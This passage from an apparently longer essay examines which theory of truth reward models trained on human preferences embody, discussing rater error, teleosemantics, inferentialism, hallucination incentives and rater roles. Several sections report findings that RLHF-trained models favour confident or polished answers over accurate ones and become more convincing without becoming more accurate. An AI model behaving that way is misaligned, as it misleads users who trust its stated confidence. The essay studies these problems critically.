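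Ignorance also affects raters' votes differently from jurors' votes. Suppose we ask people from how far away the Wall is visible, and 30% of them know. If the others guess evenly among ten wrong distances, each wrong distance gets 7% of the votes and the right one wins easily. Now suppose the same people compare the right answer with one wrong answer that has invented references. Those who don't know have only two options, and the references push them all toward the wrong one, so the right answer can lose even though the raters vote separately.

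Liu's results are consistent with this account. When Qwen3-235B wrote twelve answers to each GPQA question and then scored them itself, its highest-scored answer was right 26.3% of the time. Its most common answer was right 33.3% of the time, and the answer that the jury's independent solutions supported was right 35.9% of the time. The jury also had the advantage of including other models, so only the first two figures compare scoring with voting by the same model.

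Independent votes lose much of their advantage when there are few possible wrong answers. If the question is whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer, so a jury reaches the right answer only if most of its members already know it.

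## Whether a reward model can have a theory of truth at all

A reward model doesn't have a theory of truth in the way that Russell or Blanshard did, because it outputs a number and can't state or defend a definition. Experimenters can still ask which criterion its scores follow, but some philosophers doubt that anything inside such a network is about the world. Tree rings vary with the age of a tree, but nobody thinks they make claims about it. A reward model's scores might likewise vary with the facts without making claims about them.

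Most of the philosophical arguments concern language models trained with RLHF. They apply to reward models at least as well, because a reward model learns directly from raters' choices, while the language model learns from them only through the reward model's scores.

### What training selects for

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that theories of representation generally require an internal state to reliably carry information about some feature of the environment, and the system to use that information. Neither condition explains how a state could be wrong. If a frog's neurons fire at flies and occasionally at bees, we could say that they correctly detect "a fly or a bee". Teleosemantics uses history to solve this problem. The neurons represent flies because detecting flies fed the frog's ancestors, so firing at a bee is a mistake.

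*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue that fine-tuning directs a language model's representations toward human beliefs. Before fine-tuning, they represent only which words occur together. For a reward model, the argument would run as follows:

1. A state represents whatever it was selected to track.
2. Training on raters' choices selects states that track what raters believe.
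3. What raters believe can differ from the facts.
4. So a reward model's states represent human beliefs and not the facts.

The obvious reply is that raters' beliefs often track the facts, so a state that tracks those beliefs also tracks the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a version of this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Few people have handled enriched uranium, but others can think about it because testimony connects them to those who have. Text connects a language model to the world in the same indirect way. Developers also tell raters to reward truthful answers, which on this view gives the model the function of producing statements that fit the facts.

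A network can have this function even if it often fails to perform it. Prey animals may mistake many harmless things for predators, since a false alarm does little harm, but their alarm states still represent predators. High error rates on factual benchmarks therefore don't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière.

A better objection concerns cases where raters are wrong. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry whatever other frogs believe, but nothing in training penalises a reward model for sharing a rater's mistake. If a rater picks the false answer about the Great Wall, the reward model's loss is lower when it scores that answer above the true one. Training therefore favours raters' beliefs over the facts when the two differ, as the second premise claims.

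If anything, that premise is too generous, because raters' choices also depend on tone and on citations that don't support the claims, and training fits the model to those choices regardless of what produced them. If selection determines what a state represents, a reward model's states represent what raters choose, which depends only partly on what they believe.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that even a careful rater can't give a model contact with the world. The rater judges an answer using beliefs that come from experience, but the network receives only a number. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. It keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, because its weights reflect text about Earth and will change only if someone trains it on new text by the settlers. This shows that the model is out of date, but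 not that its words fail to refer to anything, since a letter from Earth with the same advice would still be about air.

Other philosophers dispute the first premise. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an alternative to theories that rely on a system's causal history. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct. This describes a reward model well, since developers write the guidelines, choose the raters and discard some of their labels. On this account, a reward model represents facts only to the extent that its developers made factual accuracy part of what counts as appropriate.

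Researchers could test whether a reward model misrepresents a particular fact. Millière and Buckner describe a test for a language model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the model's internal state as "plural", and changing that state to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. Researchers could run the same test on a reward model that scores a false answer above a true one. If a well-validated truth probe classifies the false answer as true, and correcting that state lowers the score, the model has probably made a factual mistake. If the probe already classifies the answer as false, the mistake is in how the model uses that information to compute the score.

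A state can represent the world without being a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the states of a purely pretrained model resemble imagining in this respect. These states serve to predict text, so a false picture of the world is no defect if it predicts the text well. Feedback that rewards truthfulness can make truth a standard for these states, which can then become beliefs.

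According to this argument, a policy's beliefs depend on its reward. By the same reasoning, the states of an ordinary reward model are correct if they help predict raters' votes. A policy could therefore acquire truth as a standard from a reward model that lacks it, but only if true answers score higher reliably enough.

### Truth as a norm among speakers

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) defend a consensus theory of truth for chatbots. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains a sentence's meaning by what follows from it and what it rules out, rather than by what it stands for. On his account, speakers keep track of what one another's claims commit them to. Anyone who says an apple is red is committed to its not being green, and others can hold them to that.

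Arai and Tsugawa first argue that a text-only model is connected to the world only through people, who can change its training text and feedback as they like. If people replaced every "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say the same. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that correspondence is the wrong theory of truth for such a model. Second, they argue that RLHF supplies a different kind of norm. Negative feedback works like a social sanction, so what the model ought to say is settled between it and the people who judge its answers.

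The apple example doesn't support the first conclusion. A child who learned only from doctored encyclopedias would make the same mistake and still be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa themselves write that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model, which makes sense only if those truths don't depend on what people tell it.

The way raters work is a problem for the second step. In Brandom's picture, speakers challenge one another and have to give reasons, but raters usually judge alone. They don't have to defend a choice to another rater, and the policy can't contest the verdict. HelpSteer2 dealt with disagreement by filtering out dissenting ratings. Even the majority's favourite can lose when training combines the votes. A panel that discussed each answer before voting would come closer to what inferentialists have in mind.

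Brandom also distinguishes what a community does from what is correct by its norms. Arai and Tsugawa try to explain the distinction by saying that members see a norm where an outside observer sees only a regularity. A reward model learns from a record of choices, so its position is closer to the observer's. If most raters carelessly prefer answers with headings, the model learns to reward headings, even if those raters would all agree on reflection that headings don't make an answer better.

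Arai and Tsugawa extend their account to feedback from AI systems, with no people involved. The evidence on shared errors is a reason for caution, because a community of models that make the same mistakes provides much less scrutiny than its size suggests.

### Indifference to truth

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF applies no standard of truth. DeVilling adapts Frankfurt's account of bullshit so that it doesn't require a speaker with intentions. In this version, an assertion is bullshit if its force depends on the payoff from impressing an audience and not on the evidence. DeVilling holds that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, and concludes that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient".

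In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot without access to a clock says it is 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologises when the user challenges it. DeVilling's title is slightly misleading, since Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars.

The claim about the gradient is too strong. The training loss has no term for truth, but the labels can still depend on it. If some raters check the facts, training will raise a true answer's score above that of an equally convincing false one. Real reward models also pick out accurate answers much more often than chance would. Truth therefore affects the reward, though polish often affects it more.

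DeVilling's claim about uncertainty is better supported. Crowdworkers overestimated the number of factual errors in cautious answers, and reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, even when those answers were wrong. The Bullshit Index results also fit DeVilling's description, although they come from policies trained for immediate user satisfaction. A reward model can't itself be a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because it asserts nothing.

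DeVilling also shows that a model with accurate confidence estimates can still mislead its users. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers as plain facts, users who trust it will believe 15 falsehoods. DeVilling proposes rewarding a model for expressing only as much confidence as its evidence supports. Microsoft AI's factuality reward already does something similar by penalizing confident errors most, so indifference to truth isn't inherent to reinforcement learning.

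Even where DeVilling is right, the reward still has a standard. A score based on the impression an answer makes tracks plausibility, which experimenters can measure like any other criterion.

### Incentives or architecture

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucination to incentives, according to a paper criticising it, *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025). Many tests score "I don't know" no better than an error, so models learn to guess confidently. The proposed remedy is to score admitting uncertainty higher than a poor guess.

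Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that no reward can solve the problem, because it lies in the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They make three claims:

- A transformer learns which words go together. It places "Socrates" near "Athens" because the words often occur together, without representing the man or the city.
- It must always produce a continuation. Where its training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something that fits, such as a citation in the right format to an article that doesn't exist.
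- Its probabilities measure how usual a piece of text is, so it can't tell when it doesn't know something.

The Licensing Oracle paper concludes that incentives affect only the surface of a model's behaviour and that a truthful system needs an outside checker. The oracle it proposes compares each claim with a structured database and makes the model abstain if the claim fails the check. It reportedly prevented every false answer in the paper's tests.

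The second claim proves little, since "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce those words, but say that it can't know when they are appropriate. TruthRL's results are hard to reconcile with this. If the model trained with its three-level reward had chosen its extra refusals at random, its correct answers would have fallen from 32.1% to about 19%, but they fell only to 31.0%. The extra refusals evidently replaced wrong answers more often than chance would predict, whether or not we call that knowledge of its own ignorance.

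The Licensing Oracle result doesn't contradict this. A checker that blocks every claim missing from a reliable database will stop falsehoods from any source, including a person who guesses. The result shows that outside checks are sufficient where such a database exists, but it doesn't show that they are the only way to reduce errors.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a reward can't supply missing facts. None of the factuality methods that Amatya's team tested made Llama 3.1 8B much better at obscure questions. In the replication of the reading experiment, accuracy stayed near chance until the policy could see the whole story. Incentives do, however, strongly affect what a model does when it lacks an answer.

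The second claim doesn't apply to reward models because they don't write anything. The first could apply, since developers usually build them from transformers. If it does, their scores should depend on how well an answer fits familiar text. Some results fit this, such as the higher scores for common words. But the reward models in Xu's experiments could no longer pick good solutions when given the wrong question, so their scores depended on more than how well a solution read.

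"Coherence" also has a weaker meaning in this dispute than it had for Blanshard. Ackermann and Emanuilov use the word for text that continues smoothly, so an invented citation can be coherent in their sense. A coherentist would ask whether the citation fits with everything else we believe, including what we know from library catalogues.

### What raters' judgements are for

Developers have some control over what their labels track, because they decide what raters are supposed to contribute. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers don't have time to judge themselves. Under *evidence*, raters provide independent information, either about a fact or about what the community believes. Under *authority*, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves,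 because they represent the public. The table applies these roles to the Great Wall question and lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

| Role | Suitable raters | What a vote for "no" means | If most raters vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can predict the developers' judgement | The developers would say no | Developers overrule them if they disagree |
| Evidence about the fact | People with knowledge or sources | The Wall probably isn't visible | Developers check whether the raters were in a position to know |
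| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | This person thinks it isn't visible | Developers record a popular misconception |
| Authority | A representative sample | The assistant should say no | Developers have a reason to follow the vote |

Only evidence about the fact aims at correspondence. Extension makes the developers' beliefs the standard, which is fine for questions about the Great Wall but risky in fields the developers don't know well. Evidence about opinion gives the crude form of consensus. Authority is hard to defend on a question of fact, since a vote can't change how wide the Wall is, but the public could reasonably decide related matters, such as how much detail an assistant should give by default.

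Each role also requires a different way of combining votes. Coyne notes that one can defend majority verdicts on facts with reasoning like Condorcet's. If five raters vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if each is more likely to be wrong than right, as in the Great Wall example, the majority is wrong even more often than a single rater. Majority voting is a good rule for facts only if the raters are good witnesses. In a poll of opinion, the split is the result, and reducing it to a verdict loses information.

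Agreement between raters can be a sign of quality when they are judging a fact, but there is no reason to expect agreement from a representative sample of a divided public. Developers who discard dissenting ratings are treating raters as witnesses to a fact or as stand-ins for the developers, whether or not they say so.

Published instructions often mix the roles. OpenAI asked its raters to judge whether answers were accurate, which requires evidence, but told them to settle borderline cases by which answer they would prefer to receive. Both considerations went into the same comparison. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. This would help, but it may not fully separate the judgements. Hosking's crowdworkers marked answers as less factual merely for being irrelevant to the prompt.

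### Profiles instead of a single theory

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) suggests asking which routes connect a system to the facts, without first choosing a theory of truth. These routes include perception, measurement, testimony and records, coherence with other claims, and practical success or failure. A system's profile describes which routes constrain it on a given task and how they can correct one another. The system here includes the network and any tools, documents or reviewers in use.

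A laboratory may produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated instrument, and later checks could expose an error. A language model may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases and may be true in both, but the lead in this sample could affect only the laboratory's result.

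Reynolds also separates inherited correction from live correction. Training text contains the results of many past corrections, so a model can benefit from measurements that people made. It has live correction only if a new discrepancy can reach it and change its output. For example, a model has live correction when it writes a program, runs it and repairs a failed test, but not when it writes the program in one attempt, even if the program works.

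An ordinary reward model inherits most of its routes to the truth from training. Pretraining supplies testimony, and the labels pass on whatever checking the raters did. The model can also respond to contradictions within an answer. But if a country changes its prime minister after training ends, nothing in the reward model will lower the score of an answer that names the old one. A factuality reward that searches current documents when scoring has a live route, and so does a program that runs the code it is scoring. A majority vote compares attempts with one another without adding any new information about the world.

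Reynolds predicts that each route will help mainly on tasks that need it. Voting should help where a model's answers are inconsistent, and retrieval where the model lacks a record. Feedback from human preferences should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. Earlier results fit these predictions fairly well. Majority voting worked in mathematics but couldn't correct a misconception that most attempts shared. Wen's policies became more convincing with almost no gain in accuracy.

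These results are a weak test of the theory of routes, because a simpler account predicts most of them too. On that account, a model should do better when it receives information that the task requires. Reynolds accepts this and proposes a harder test, in which researchers fix the profiles in advance and then check whether those profiles predict results for new combinations of routes and tasks better than the simpler account does.

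A profile also doesn't show how much each route affects a score. Two reward models could inherit the same routes, but one could weight errors more heavily than polish while the other does the reverse. Distinguishing them requires experiments on the scores.
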